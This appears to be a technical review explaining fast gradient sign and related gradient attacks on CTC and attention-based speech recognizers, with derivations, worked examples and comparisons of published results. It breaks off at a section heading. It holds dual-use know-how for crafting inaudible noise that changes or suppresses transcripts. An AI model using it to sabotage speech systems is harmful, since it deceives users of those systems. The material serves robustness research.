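# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on CTC and attention-based speech recognizers, and how their effectiveness compares

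## Two kinds of speech recognizer and how adversarial noise is measured

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Most current systems are end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network takes in sound and outputs letters or short pieces of words. These systems share a weakness with neural networks that classify images. An attacker who can inspect the network can compute a faint noise that changes the transcript when added to a recording, while a listener still hears the original sentence. The altered recording is called an adversarial example.

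Most end-to-end speech recognizers follow one of two designs. The older one uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that Graves and colleagues (2006) introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*. The other is the attention-based encoder-decoder ("attention model"), which produces the transcript one token (a letter or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers have attacked both designs and disagree about which is easier to disrupt, partly because they measured different things.

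Both designs are in wide use. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, counted 26 CTC decoders and 32 attention-based Transformer decoders among the open models on their public ranking as of 27 March 2026. Another 12 models used a large language model as the decoder, which also works token by token, and 8 were transducers, a separate family. CTC trades accuracy for speed. The top-ranked model has an attention-based decoder, gets 5.42% of words wrong and transcribes 525 seconds of audio per second of computing. The best CTC model ranks 34th and gets 7.40% of words wrong, but runs about five times as fast.

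### From waveform to encoder

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Speech research usually works with 16,000 samples per second. Most recognizers condense these into log-mel features before passing them to the neural network. *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise* (Andronic, 2020) describes the steps. The program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and fades each one out at its edges. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of every frequency in the window. The program squares these strengths and discards the phase, which describes how the frequencies line up in time. A bank of 80 filters, wider at high frequencies where human hearing is coarser, adds up the energy in each band. The logarithm of each sum is a feature.

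Andronic's windows are 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, long. *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Battenberg, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses 20-millisecond windows and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. At that rate, with 80 bands, ten seconds of speech become about 1,000 frames of 80 numbers each.

The encoder, a deep neural network, turns the frames into a sequence of vectors h₁, …, h_L, each of which describes a stretch of sound in its context. There are often fewer vectors than frames. The encoder in Kim, Hori and Watanabe's *Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning* (2016) keeps one vector for every four frames, which would leave 250 for the ten-second recording.

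The two designs can be identical up to this point. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a project covering more than 1,600 languages, starts both its CTC and its attention-type recognizers from the same kind of pretrained encoder, which takes in the waveform directly. The CTC version adds a single linear layer on top, while the attention version adds a Transformer decoder.

### The CTC output and its loss

At each encoder frame t, the output layer of a CTC recognizer gives a probability q_t(k) to every label k in the alphabet and to one extra label, the blank ∅, which means "no letter here". Choosing one label per frame gives a frame-by-frame labelling π. A fixed rule collapses π into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the example a a b ∅ ∅ b, which collapses to "abb". Without the blanks between them, the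 two b's would merge into one.

Many labellings collapse to the same text, and CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them:

P(y | x) = Σ_π Π_t q_t(π_t), with π running over every labelling that collapses to y

L_CTC = −ln P(y* | x)

Here x is the input and y* the reference transcript. Suppose a recording has only two frames. The layer gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in frame one and 0.5 in frame two, and the blank gets the rest. Three labellings collapse to "a": a a, a ∅ and ∅ a. Their probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so P("a") = 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. Real recordings have far too many labellings to list, so the forward-backward algorithm computes the sum by dynamic programming instead.

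The product in the formula is based on the assumption that, given the audio, the label in one frame does not depend on the labels in the others. A CTC layer therefore cannot take account of the letters it has already output, and its typical errors are misspellings. For example, Battenberg and colleagues' CTC model, with no language model, transcribed "play the black eyed peas songs" as "lading to black irpen songs". CTC also forces the text to follow the audio from left to right, with at most one letter per encoder frame.

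### The attention decoder, its loss, and the hybrid

An attention decoder works through the transcript instead of through the frames. At step u it computes a weight for every encoder vector, forms the weighted average c_u, and from c_u and the tokens so far it computes a probability for each possible next token. It stops when it outputs a special end-of-sentence token. The probability of a whole transcript is a product of conditional probabilities, and its negative logarithm is a sum. Kim and colleagues write the loss as

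L_att = −Σ_u ln P(y*_u | x, y*_1, …, y*_{u−1})

Each term is the cross-entropy of one token. If the decoder gives the letters of "cat" the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the end token 0.99, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.39.

The stars on the earlier tokens indicate that they come from the reference. In the loss, the decoder continues from these tokens even if it would have produced different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and attacks that use the training loss also use it. In normal use, the decoder continues from its own output, including any errors. The section on attention losses explains how the sum over tokens spreads an attacker's noise over the sentence.

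The attention weights don't have to move steadily through the recording, so the decoder can stop early or return to the same sounds repeatedly. Battenberg and colleagues show a silent clip for which their attention model produced a sentence that keeps repeating "get to", while the CTC model correctly output nothing.

Kim and colleagues combined the two designs. Their hybrid CTC/attention model has one encoder with both outputs on top, and its training loss is a weighted sum:

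L = λ·L_CTC + (1 − λ)·L_att, with λ between 0 and 1

The CTC part pushes the encoder towards a left-to-right alignment. On recordings of read newspaper text, the hybrid with λ = 0.2 got 7.36% of characters wrong, compared with 8.97% for CTC alone and 8.17% for the better of two attention models. A hybrid is also useful for robustness experiments because an attacker can compute noise from either loss on the same encoder. Comparing the two losses this way avoids many of the differences between separately built systems.

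### The fast gradient sign method

Training computes how the loss changes with each weight of the network and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each input value. The list of these slopes is the gradient ∇L. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

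x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Every input value moves by the same small amount ε, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative.

Close to x, the loss is roughly linear, so noise δ changes it by about Σ_i δ_i·∂L/∂x_i. If no δ_i may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when every δ_i has size ε and the same sign as its slope, which is why FGSM uses only the sign. The loss then rises by about ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute slope. Since n is large, a tiny ε is enough to raise the loss substantially. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If the slopes are of similar magnitude, it changes the loss by something like ε·m·√n, up or down. For the 80,000 feature values of a ten-second recording, FGSM would change the loss about 280 times as much as random noise.

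For logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, the sign step is exactly the most damaging noise within the limit, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks it is an approximation, and the explanation for why it works, that networks behave almost linearly, has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced image classifiers exactly along straight lines from an input and found more bends in the FGSM direction than in random directions, the opposite of what that explanation assumes. FGSM still works, but a single step often misses the most damaging noise. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio report that FGSM produced an error rate of about 63% to 69% on a large image collection over a sixteenfold range of ε. An attack that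 recomputed the gradient over many small steps, each towards the label the model rated least likely, exceeded 99%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual multi-step attack on recognizers, also recomputes the gradient at each step.

The formula with the plus sign raises the loss on a reference transcript and so drives the model away from it. An attacker who wants a particular sentence y_target has to lower the loss on that sentence, and the sign flips:

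x' = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, y_target))

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) has a plus sign in its formula for targeted attacks, but the text describes a step that minimizes the loss, which requires a minus sign.

### What the attacker knows and wants

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only the model's transcripts, but can still compute noise on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the target model.

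An untargeted attack aims for any wrong transcript, while a targeted attack aims for a specific sentence that the attacker chooses. Carlini and Wagner saw little value in untargeted attacks on speech because changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" gains an attacker almost nothing. That is fair for a single misspelling, but strong untargeted noise can make every word in the transcript wrong, which amounts to denial of service.

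A reader cannot tell which kind of attack a paper ran from the formula alone. Żelasko and colleagues gave FGSM and PGD random sentences as targets, but the models practically never output those sentences. The researchers therefore interpreted their results as denial of service, and comparisons with other studies should treat them the same way.

### Word errors, character errors and the target

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A program finds the smallest number of substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I that turn the reference into the model's output, and divides by the number N of words in the reference:

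WER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on letters. CER and WER can differ widely because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. Andronic's recognizer had a CER of 17.8% and a WER of 41.4% on the same unattacked recordings, with errors such as "mable homes" for "mabel holmes". Comparing a CER from one study with a WER from another therefore reveals little.

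Insertions can push either rate above 100%. Suppose the reference is "turn it off" and a decoder stuck in a loop outputs "i want to get to get to". No word matches, so there are three substitutions and four insertions, which gives 7/3, or 233%. A model that outputs nothing makes three deletions and scores 100%. Both transcripts are useless, but the first scores more than twice as high. This can distort a comparison of the two designs, since looping is a known fault of attention decoders. The highest WER that Żelasko and colleagues report, 485.7%, belongs to an attention model under FGSM with very loud noise. Differences above 100% mostly reflect how many extra words a broken model outputs, and a few recordings that cause looping can dominate an average.

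For targeted attacks, target WER compares the output with the attacker's sentence instead of the true transcript, so a low value means the attack succeeded. Żelasko and colleagues ran a stronger targeted attack on a CTC recognizer and measured a WER of 102.4% against the true transcript and 5.1% against the target. Carlini and Wagner use a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the output matches the target exactly.

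### How loud the noise is

An error rate under attack can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the noise, δ. The most common limit is on the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means no input value may change by more than ε. FGSM changes every value by the full ε unless the gradient there is zero. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²), instead limits the total energy of the noise, so an attack can concentrate it in a few moments of the recording.

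Neither number says how the noise compares with the speech. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does, in decibels:

SNR = 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means fainter noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, fix the SNR and derive the L2 limit on the noise from it as ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20), where x is the original audio. This limit follows from defining SNR as 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), where δ is the noise, but their printed definition puts the 20 inside the logarithm, which does not agree with the limit. They treat 20 dB as roughly the level at which noise stops disturbing comprehension and 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible, but warn that norms match human hearing poorly.

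Converting a maximum-norm limit into an SNR limit requires knowing the loudness of the speech. For example, one second of audio with 16,000 samples on a scale from −1 to 1 and a root-mean-square level of 0.05 has ‖x‖₂ = 0.05·√16,000 ≈ 6.32. FGSM noise with ε = 0.001 has ‖δ‖₂ = 0.001·√16,000 ≈ 0.126. The ratio is 50, so the SNR is 20·log₁₀(50) ≈ 34 dB. This result depends on the level of the voice but not on the length of the recording, which cancels out. The table repeats the conversion for the five values of ε that Żelasko and colleagues tested, assuming they used the same scale, and adds a quieter recording.

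| ε (maximum norm) | SNR, speech level 0.05 | SNR, speech level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54 dB | 40 dB |
| 0.001 | 34 dB | 20 dB |
| 0.01 | 14 dB | 0 dB |
| 0.1 | −6 dB | −20 dB |
| 0.2 | −12 dB | −26 dB |

At the two largest settings, the noise is louder than the speech, so failing there doesn't show any special weakness in a recognizer. The small settings are the informative ones. PGD noise doesn't have to use the full ε everywhere, so its SNR can be somewhat higher than the value in the table.

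Carlini and Wagner use another scale, which compares the loudest sample of the noise with the loudest sample of the speech. They report an average of −31 dB for their first attack, which is not the same as an SNR of 31 dB. Speech has high peaks and FGSM noise is flat, so if the voice in the worked example peaks at 0.5, the noise with an SNR of 34 dB measures −54 dB on their scale.

### Noise in the features or in the waveform

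A gradient-based attack can add noise to the log-mel features or to the audio samples. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, added it to the features to produce extra training data, moving every feature value by exactly +ε or −ε. Carlini and Wagner carried the gradient back through the feature extraction to the samples, as did Żelasko and colleagues, who first had to make the feature extraction of their attention model differentiable.

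Computing adversarial noise for the features takes less computation than for the waveform, but the altered features must still be converted into sound. The features lack phase, and the filters have merged neighbouring frequencies. Overlapping windows also share samples, so if every feature value can change freely, there may be no waveform that produces the resulting features. Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) accept this limitation in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* and add noise to the features, on the grounds that they are testing the model and not human hearing.

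Andronic measured how converting altered features to audio and back changes an attack's effect. She inverted each step of the feature extraction and used an iterative algorithm to estimate the missing phase. On clean speech, the round trip added only 1.3 percentage points to the CER. The attack raised the CER from 17.8% to 70.5% when the recognizer received the altered features directly, and to 62.2% after the round trip. About five-sixths of the increase survived the conversion, which suggests that attacks on features are informative about attacks on sound, though they overstate the effect. The estimate comes from one hybrid recognizer and one setting of ε.

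The effect of a given ε on features depends on how the features are scaled. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all use ε = 0.3 in some of their experiments. Andronic's features are base-10 logarithms without further normalization, so a step of 0.3 doubles or halves the energy in every band. With natural logarithms, the same step would change the energy by about a third, and with normalized features the change would depend on the data. None of these values can be compared with an ε of 0.001 on a waveform.

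The division between the two domains has become less strict in recent work. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters learned speech features and then generates a new waveform from them with a network called a vocoder.

### The true transcript or the model's own

An untargeted attack needs a reference to move away from, such as the correct transcript. Kurakin and colleagues found a problem with using the correct label when they trained image classifiers on FGSM noise as a defence. The classifiers did better on new FGSM images than on clean ones, because the noise depends on the correct label in a simple, predictable way and the classifiers had learned to infer the label from it. This effect, which they named label leaking, disappeared when they built the noise without the true label, and also when they used many steps. They therefore recommend using the model's own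 most likely label instead of the true one.

Kürzinger and colleagues follow this advice for speech. They compute the noise against the recognizer's own transcript of the clean recording, whereas Andronic uses the true transcript. Leaking should not arise in a recognizer that has never trained on FGSM noise, but the choice of transcript still affects the result. If the recognizer's transcript contains an error, noise that pushes the model away from its own output can push it towards the right word, and the WER against the true transcript may fall. This happens more often with less accurate recognizers. Using the model's own transcript has another advantage for attention models, because the prefix in the teacher-forced loss is then the one the decoder follows on the clean recording, and it keeps following that prefix until the noise makes it diverge.

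## The fast gradient sign method on the CTC loss

To apply FGSM to a CTC recognizer, an attacker needs the gradient of the CTC loss with respect to the input. This loss sums over all labellings that collapse to the transcript. A ten-second recording might have 250 encoder frames and a 100-character transcript, which gives about 10¹⁰² such labellings if no letter is doubled. The gradient still takes little computation and has a simple form.

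### Summing over all labellings

The forward-backward algorithm uses the fact that the labellings share most of their parts. It first writes the transcript with a blank before, between and after the letters, so "cat" becomes ∅ c ∅ a ∅ t ∅. A transcript of U letters has 2U + 1 positions in this form. A valid labelling starts on one of the first two positions and ends on one of the last two. From one frame to the next, it can stay, move one position right, or jump over a blank if the letters on either side differ and so cannot merge.

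Let α_t(s) be the total probability of all partial labellings that are on position s at frame t. The forward pass computes these values frame by frame:

α_t(s) = q_t(s)·[α_{t−1}(s) + α_{t−1}(s−1) + α_{t−1}(s−2)]

Here q_t(s) is the model's probability for the symbol at position s, and the last term is included only where a jump is allowed. Adding the α values for the last two positions at the final frame gives P(y | x). A backward pass computes β_t(s), the total probability of all ways to finish the labelling after frame t. The product α_t(s)·β_t(s) is the total probability of all valid labellings that pass through position s at frame t.

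Novosad (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* that the amount of computation grows with the number of frames times the length of the transcript. For the ten-second recording, each pass computes 250 × 201 values, about 50,000.

### The gradient at each frame

The two passes also give γ_t(k), the quantity that determines the gradient. It is the sum of α_t(s)·β_t(s) over all positions s that hold label k, divided by P(y | x). This is the probability that frame t carries label k, given that the whole labelling collapses to the transcript. At every frame, the values γ_t(k) add up to 1 over the labels. Novosad calls γ_t(k) the alignment posterior, while Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021), in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?*, call it the soft alignment.

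The probability of every labelling that uses label k at frame t contains the factor q_t(k) exactly once. Raising ln q_t(k) by a tiny amount h therefore multiplies the probability of those labellings by about 1 + h and leaves the others unchanged. Those labellings contribute a share γ_t(k) of P(y | x), so ln P(y | x) rises by about h·γ_t(k).

The second step accounts for the softmax, the function that turns the network's raw scores, or logits z_t(k), into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one logit by h raises the log-probability of its own label by h·(1 − q_t(k)) and lowers that of every other label by h·q_t(k). Weighting these changes by γ and reversing the sign, because the loss is −ln P, gives

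∂L_CTC / ∂z_t(k) = q_t(k) − γ_t(k)

This is the model's probability for the label minus the label's probability given the transcript. Novosad gives the same difference as the gradient with respect to the log-probabilities, but by his own identity that gradient is −γ_t(k). The difference is the gradient only with respect to the logits. Zeyer and colleagues use the difference correctly in a proof about the output layer's bias term.

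A letter that doesn't occur in the transcript has γ_t(k) = 0, so the gradient with respect to its logit is q_t(k), and raising that logit always raises the loss. Where the model already agrees with the transcript, q and γ are nearly equal, so the gradient is close to zero.

### From the output back to the sound

The attacker then carries these differences back through the encoder. By the chain rule,

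∇_x L_CTC = Σ_t Σ_k (q_t(k) − γ_t(k))·∇_x z_t(k)

Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer method used to compute gradients in training, evaluates the double sum in one backward pass. Each input value usually affects many encoder frames, so its slope combines contributions from all of them. FGSM keeps only the sign of that slope.

One backward pass therefore covers the whole sentence. The attacker supplies the text but doesn't have to align its letters with the recording, because γ distributes them over the frames according to the model's probabilities. Kürzinger and colleagues use their hybrid recognizer's own transcript as the text, which they take from the attention decoder because that is faster than decoding with both outputs. The CTC layer might have transcribed the recording differently, so their CTC noise can push its output away from a sentence it would not have produced.

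### A two-frame example

Suppose a recording has two encoder frames, the only symbols are "a" and the blank, and the transcript is "a". The model gives "a" a probability of 0.9 in the first frame and 0.2 in the second. The valid labellings are a a, a ∅ and ∅ a, with probabilities 0.18, 0.72 and 0.02. They add up to 0.92, so the loss is −ln 0.92 = 0.083.

Labellings with "a" in the first frame account for 0.90 of the 0.92, so γ₁(a) = 0.978. Those with "a" in the second frame account for 0.20 of the 0.92, so γ₂(a) = 0.217. There are only two symbols, so the log-odds of "a", ln(q/(1 − q)), are enough to describe each frame. The gradient with respect to these log-odds is again q − γ, which is 0.9 − 0.978 = −0.078 in the first frame and 0.2 − 0.217 = −0.017 in the second. Both are negative, so an untargeted attacker lowers both log-odds.

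If the log-odds were the input, FGSM with ε = 1 would lower each by exactly 1, even though one slope is more than four times as steep as the other. The table shows the results for this step and for a larger step of 2.2.

| Step | P("a") in frame 1 | P("a") in frame 2 | P(transcript "a") | Loss | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.920 | 0.083 | a ∅ |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.084 | 0.788 | 0.239 | a ∅ |
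| 2.2 | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.513 | 0.668 | ∅ ∅ |

A step of 1 almost triples the loss. The linear approximation, which uses only the slopes, gave an increase to 0.179, so it is already visibly off. However, the most probable labelling still starts with "a", and the transcript does not change. The loss can rise without changing the transcript because it also rises when a correct letter becomes less certain. In a targeted attack, this means effort is wasted on letters that are already right, so Carlini and Wagner designed a second loss for their iterative attack.

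At a step of 2.2, the outcome depends on the decoder. Greedy decoding takes the most probable labelling and collapses it, which here gives an empty transcript. The labellings that collapse to "a" still have a combined probability of 0.513, so a decoder that compared whole transcripts would output "a". Beam search, which follows several labellings at once, approximates such a decoder. The same noise can therefore change the output of one CTC system but not another, even if both have the same weights. Reports of error rates under attack need to include the decoding method.

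### Early attacks on CTC recognizers

In 2017, Iter, Huang and Jermann carried out one of the earliest attacks of this kind on a trained WaveNet-style recognizer, a convolutional network that adapts a design for generating audio and is trained with CTC. According to *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system* (Dong, Yan and Wang, 2021), their method was mainly based on FGSM. Iter and colleagues extracted mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) from the speech, added the noise to them and rebuilt a waveform from the result, according to *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2017). MFCCs are a compressed form of the log-mel features, so the rebuilding starts from even less information than Andronic's conversion did.

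Carlini and Wagner tested FGSM directly on the waveform the following year. They attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a recurrent CTC recognizer that outputs character probabilities 50 times a second. They found that a single step could make the transcript wrong but could not produce a sentence of their choice.

To see why, they compared two straight lines that start at the same recording. One leads to an adversarial example that their iterative attack had found, and the other goes equally far in the gradient-sign direction. Along both, they measured the CTC loss on the target sentence, which a targeted attacker wants to lower. Close to the recording, the loss falls faster in the gradient-sign direction. But it soon flattens out there, while along the other line it keeps falling to below 10, where the recognizer outputs the target.

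An attack can succeed with a loss of 10, even though this corresponds to a probability of only about 0.00005, because the probability of a labelling is a product over all frames. Five seconds of audio give 250 frames in DeepSpeech, and if each frame gives its best label a probability of 0.96, the whole labelling has a probability of 0.96²⁵⁰, which is a loss of about 10. The threshold therefore applies only to recordings of roughly that length.

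Carlini and Wagner attribute the plateau to the MFCC computation and the many recurrent steps in the network, which together make the output highly nonlinear in the input. The CTC loss also adds some curvature, because γ depends on the model's current probabilities. The two-frame example shows this if the alphabet also contains "b", with a probability of 0.01 in each frame taken from the blank, and the attacker wants the transcript "b". The labelling b ∅ then accounts for 89% of the target's probability, so the gradient pushes toward a "b" in the first frame. The slope for "b" there is −0.89, more than ten times as steep as the slope in the untargeted attack. A targeted attack on a confident recognizer thus starts with a strong signal, which fits the steep initial drop that Carlini and Wagner saw. But that signal reflects the letter placement that was most likely before any noise was added.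 As the noise grows, a different placement may become easier, and a single step cannot adjust to that change.

One of the lines in the comparison ends at a known adversarial example, so it had to succeed. The comparison shows only that a suitable direction existed and that the first gradient did not point along it. Gradients can still work for targeted attacks, since the iterative attack found its example by recomputing them. Carlini and Wagner give no error rates for targeted or untargeted FGSM, adding only that optimization can cause a wrong transcript with less noise.

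Later accounts sometimes confuse FGSM with the iterative attack. Kürzinger and colleagues credit Carlini with attacking DeepSpeech by applying FGSM to the CTC loss, but the attack that reached chosen sentences was the iterative one. FGSM remained in use on DeepSpeech for untargeted noise. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) describes audio CAPTCHAs with noise meant to stop a recognizer from transcribing them. It raises the CTC loss on the true transcript with both FGSM and PGD, taking the gradient back through the MFCC step to the waveform. A single step can be enough for this purpose because any sufficiently wrong transcript will do.

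### Why CTC outputs are peaked

CTC recognizers tend to output mostly blanks, with a brief, high-probability spike for each letter. A letter that lasts a tenth of a second in the recording may appear in only one frame of the output. Zeyer and colleagues traced this behaviour to how CTC training starts.

If the transcript is the single letter "a" and the recording has T frames, each valid labelling consists of zero or more blanks, then one or more "a"s, then zero or more blanks. There are T(T + 1)/2 such labellings. An untrained network that gives both symbols equal probability in every frame makes them all equally likely, so γ can be found by counting them. For T = 5, the 15 labellings have 75 frames in total, of which 40 (53%) are blank. For T = 100, 66% are blank. The first training steps therefore raise the blank's probability in most frames, whatever the recording contains.

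The imbalance then reinforces itself during training. When Zeyer and colleagues trained a model that could learn only one fixed pair of probabilities for the five-frame case, it assigned the blank a probability of 72%, above the 53% that counting gives. *DESign* (2025), a paper on recognizing sign language from video with CTC, describes the same feedback, in which the most probable labelling contributes most to the gradient, so training makes it even more probable and concentrates the probability in a few frames.

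Zeyer and colleagues constructed an example in which the feedback makes the recognizer useless. They gave a simple network inputs that revealed the correct label of every frame, and proved that training from equal probabilities still converges to a model that outputs only blanks. That network saw one frame at a time. A recurrent network, which can use context to decide where a spike belongs, learned a similar task perfectly. Whether its output became peaked depended on the number of frames per letter. With three letters, the output did not become peaked in recordings of up to 20 frames, but tended to in longer ones. Training with a loss that divides each probability by the label's average frequency removed the peaks in their examples, so the peaks are caused by the CTC loss and not by the network.

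*Segmentation-free Goodness of Pronunciation* (2025), a paper on scoring learners' pronunciation, offers a measure called blank coverage, which is the average probability of the blank over all frames of a dataset. It is 0.45 in the two-frame example. Blank coverage measures peaks in time, which the paper distinguishes from peaks over symbols, where one label has nearly all of a frame's probability.

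Current recognizers may be less peaked than they are usually described to be. Novosad computed γ on 100 recordings of read English, using a model trained with a variant of CTC that penalizes inconsistent outputs on two distorted versions of the same recording. The blank had a γ above 0.99 in 34.2% of frames and below 0.5 in 34.7%, and he classed the remaining 31.1% as ambiguous. In ordinary CTC models, according to earlier work he cites, the blank dominates 70% to 90% of frames, and he credits the training penalty for the difference. The short outputs could also contribute, because his model has only 3.76 frames per token, and Zeyer and colleagues saw no peaks below about seven frames per letter. If his model were fully peaked, with one frame per token and blanks everywhere else, the blank would fill 73% of the frames, so the model is clearly far from that.

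### What peaks could mean for an attacker

None of these four papers attacked a recognizer, but the gradient formula suggests how peaks might matter to an attack. Peaks remove redundancy: if a letter fills five frames, greedy decoding loses it only when all five change to something else, whereas a letter with a single spike is lost when that one frame changes. An attacker can also target the blank frames, since changing any of them to a letter can add that letter to the transcript.

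A confident spike is also harder to overturn. At a probability of 0.9, the log-odds of a letter against the blank are 2.2, and at 0.999 they are 6.9, so the noise has to shift the log-odds about three times as far. Whether the lack of redundancy outweighs the added confidence depends on how strongly the encoder responds to small changes in the sound.

High confidence also affects which letters the noise disrupts. If a spike of 0.999 is followed by a frame in which "a" has a probability of only 0.001, the gradient at the spike is about −0.001, compared with −0.078 for the less certain letter in the example. FGSM keeps only the sign of the input gradient, so a small gradient does not shrink the noise. But where a confident letter and an uncertain one depend on the same input values, the uncertain letter largely determines the signs. A single step will then mostly attack the parts of the sentence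 where the recognizer's confidence was already low, and may leave the confident parts intact.

Peaks also make the sum over labellings matter less in practice. When one labelling holds nearly all the probability, γ is close to 1 for its label in each frame and close to 0 for the others. The CTC gradient is then almost the same as that of an ordinary classifier applied frame by frame with this labelling as the target. The attacker still doesn't have to supply an alignment, but the other labellings hardly affect the noise.

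FGSM limits the noise in each audio sample separately, so it can't reduce the noise in blank stretches to allow more at a spike. An attack with an L2 limit can, because it limits the total noise. Peaked outputs should therefore help an L2 attack more than FGSM, provided that each encoder frame still corresponds to a short stretch of sound.

One result from Carlini and Wagner fits the idea that letters are easier to remove than to create. Their iterative attack could turn any phrase into silence with noise more than 45 dB below the speech, measured by peak amplitude, whereas producing a chosen sentence required noise averaging 31 dB below it. The peaks in CTC's output are only one possible reason for this difference. A chosen sentence requires the right letters in the right order, while the silence attack accepted either a blank or a space in every frame, which is an easier goal for any recognizer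 that outputs text frame by frame.

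## The fast gradient sign method on attention losses summed over tokens

CTC gives one loss for a whole sentence, but an attention decoder gives one cross-entropy for every token. FGSM needs a single number to differentiate. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition*, obtained one by adding the cross-entropies together. They wanted noisy training data for Mandarin recognizers, on the reasoning that a disturbance in the sound spreads easily to the wording when one model handles both. Kürzinger and colleagues give the formula, which in the notation used so far is

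x' = x + ε·sign(∇_x Σ_u ℓ_u), where ℓ_u is the cross-entropy of token u

The sum is simply the attention loss L_att on the reference transcript y*.

The encoder processes the recording once, and the decoder computes the probability of every reference token. One backward pass through both then gives the gradient of the summed loss, however long the sentence is.

### What the sum does to the noise

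At the decoder's output, the gradient looks much like the CTC gradient. If p_u(k) is the probability of label k at step u and z_u(k) its logit, then

∂ℓ_u / ∂z_u(k) = p_u(k) − 1 if k is the reference token, and p_u(k) otherwise

An attention decoder has exactly one correct label per step, whereas CTC replaces the 1 with the alignment posterior γ, which is spread over many frames. In the earlier example of "cat", the slopes at the correct logits are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.05 for the letters and −0.01 for the end token. The slope for "a" is therefore twenty times as steep as the slope for the end token before the gradient reaches the encoder.

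The gradient of the summed loss with respect to the input is the sum of the gradients of the individual token losses. At a given input value, two tokens' gradients add up if they have the same sign; otherwise they partly cancel, and the larger one determines which way FGSM moves the value. As with the letters in CTC, tokens' gradients conflict only where the tokens depend on the same piece of sound.

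In practice, the losses of different tokens often depend on overlapping sets of frames, because a bidirectional recurrent encoder, or one with self-attention, lets every frame influence every encoder vector. The decoder adds to this overlap. In the location-aware attention that Andronic describes, the attention weights at each step depend partly on the previous step's weights and decoder state. Noise that shifts the decoder's attention early in the sentence can therefore change the losses of later tokens, even when the earlier tokens are held fixed.

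Dividing the summed loss by the number of tokens doesn't change the FGSM noise, because it scales the whole gradient by the same factor and leaves every sign unchanged. The average cross-entropy that Sun and colleagues used in 2018 would therefore give the same noise as the sum. Dividing does matter in attacks that add a loudness penalty to the loss, because it weakens the loss relative to the penalty.

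A small example shows how cancellation works. Suppose the input has only two values and the transcript three tokens, with the gradients

g₁ = (0.9, −0.1), g₂ = (−0.5, −0.2), g₃ = (−0.3, 0.1)

The plain sum of the token gradients is (0.1, −0.2), so FGSM raises the first input value and lowers the second. To first order, this raises the loss of token 1 by ε·(0.9 + 0.1) = 1.0ε. It lowers the losses of the other two tokens, so the recognizer assigns them higher probabilities.

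Alternatively, each gradient can be divided by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, before adding. The norms here are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, which gives scaled gradients of (0.9, −0.1), (−0.71, −0.29) and (−0.75, 0.25). Their sum is about (−0.56, −0.14), so FGSM now lowers both values.

| Noise | Signs | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the plain sum | (+, −) | +1.0ε | −0.3ε | −0.4ε | +0.3ε |
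| From the normalized sum | (−, −) | −0.8ε | +0.7ε | +0.2ε | +0.1ε |

The L1 norm of a token's gradient, multiplied by ε, is also the most that any noise within the limit could raise that token's loss. Three separate attacks, each on one token, would raise the three losses by a total of 2.1ε. A single noise used against all three tokens would raise their total loss by at most a seventh of that.

To first order, noise computed from the plain sum raises the total loss at least as much as any other noise of the same size. But an error rate counts wrong tokens, and the plain sum puts all its effect into one token. If each rise in the table were enough to change a token, the normalized sum would cause two errors and the plain sum one. The rises may be too small, however. Normalizing gives a token predicted with near certainty the same weight as a doubtful one, so the noise can go toward raising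 losses that stay far too low to change the output.

### A fixed prefix in the attack and a changing one in use

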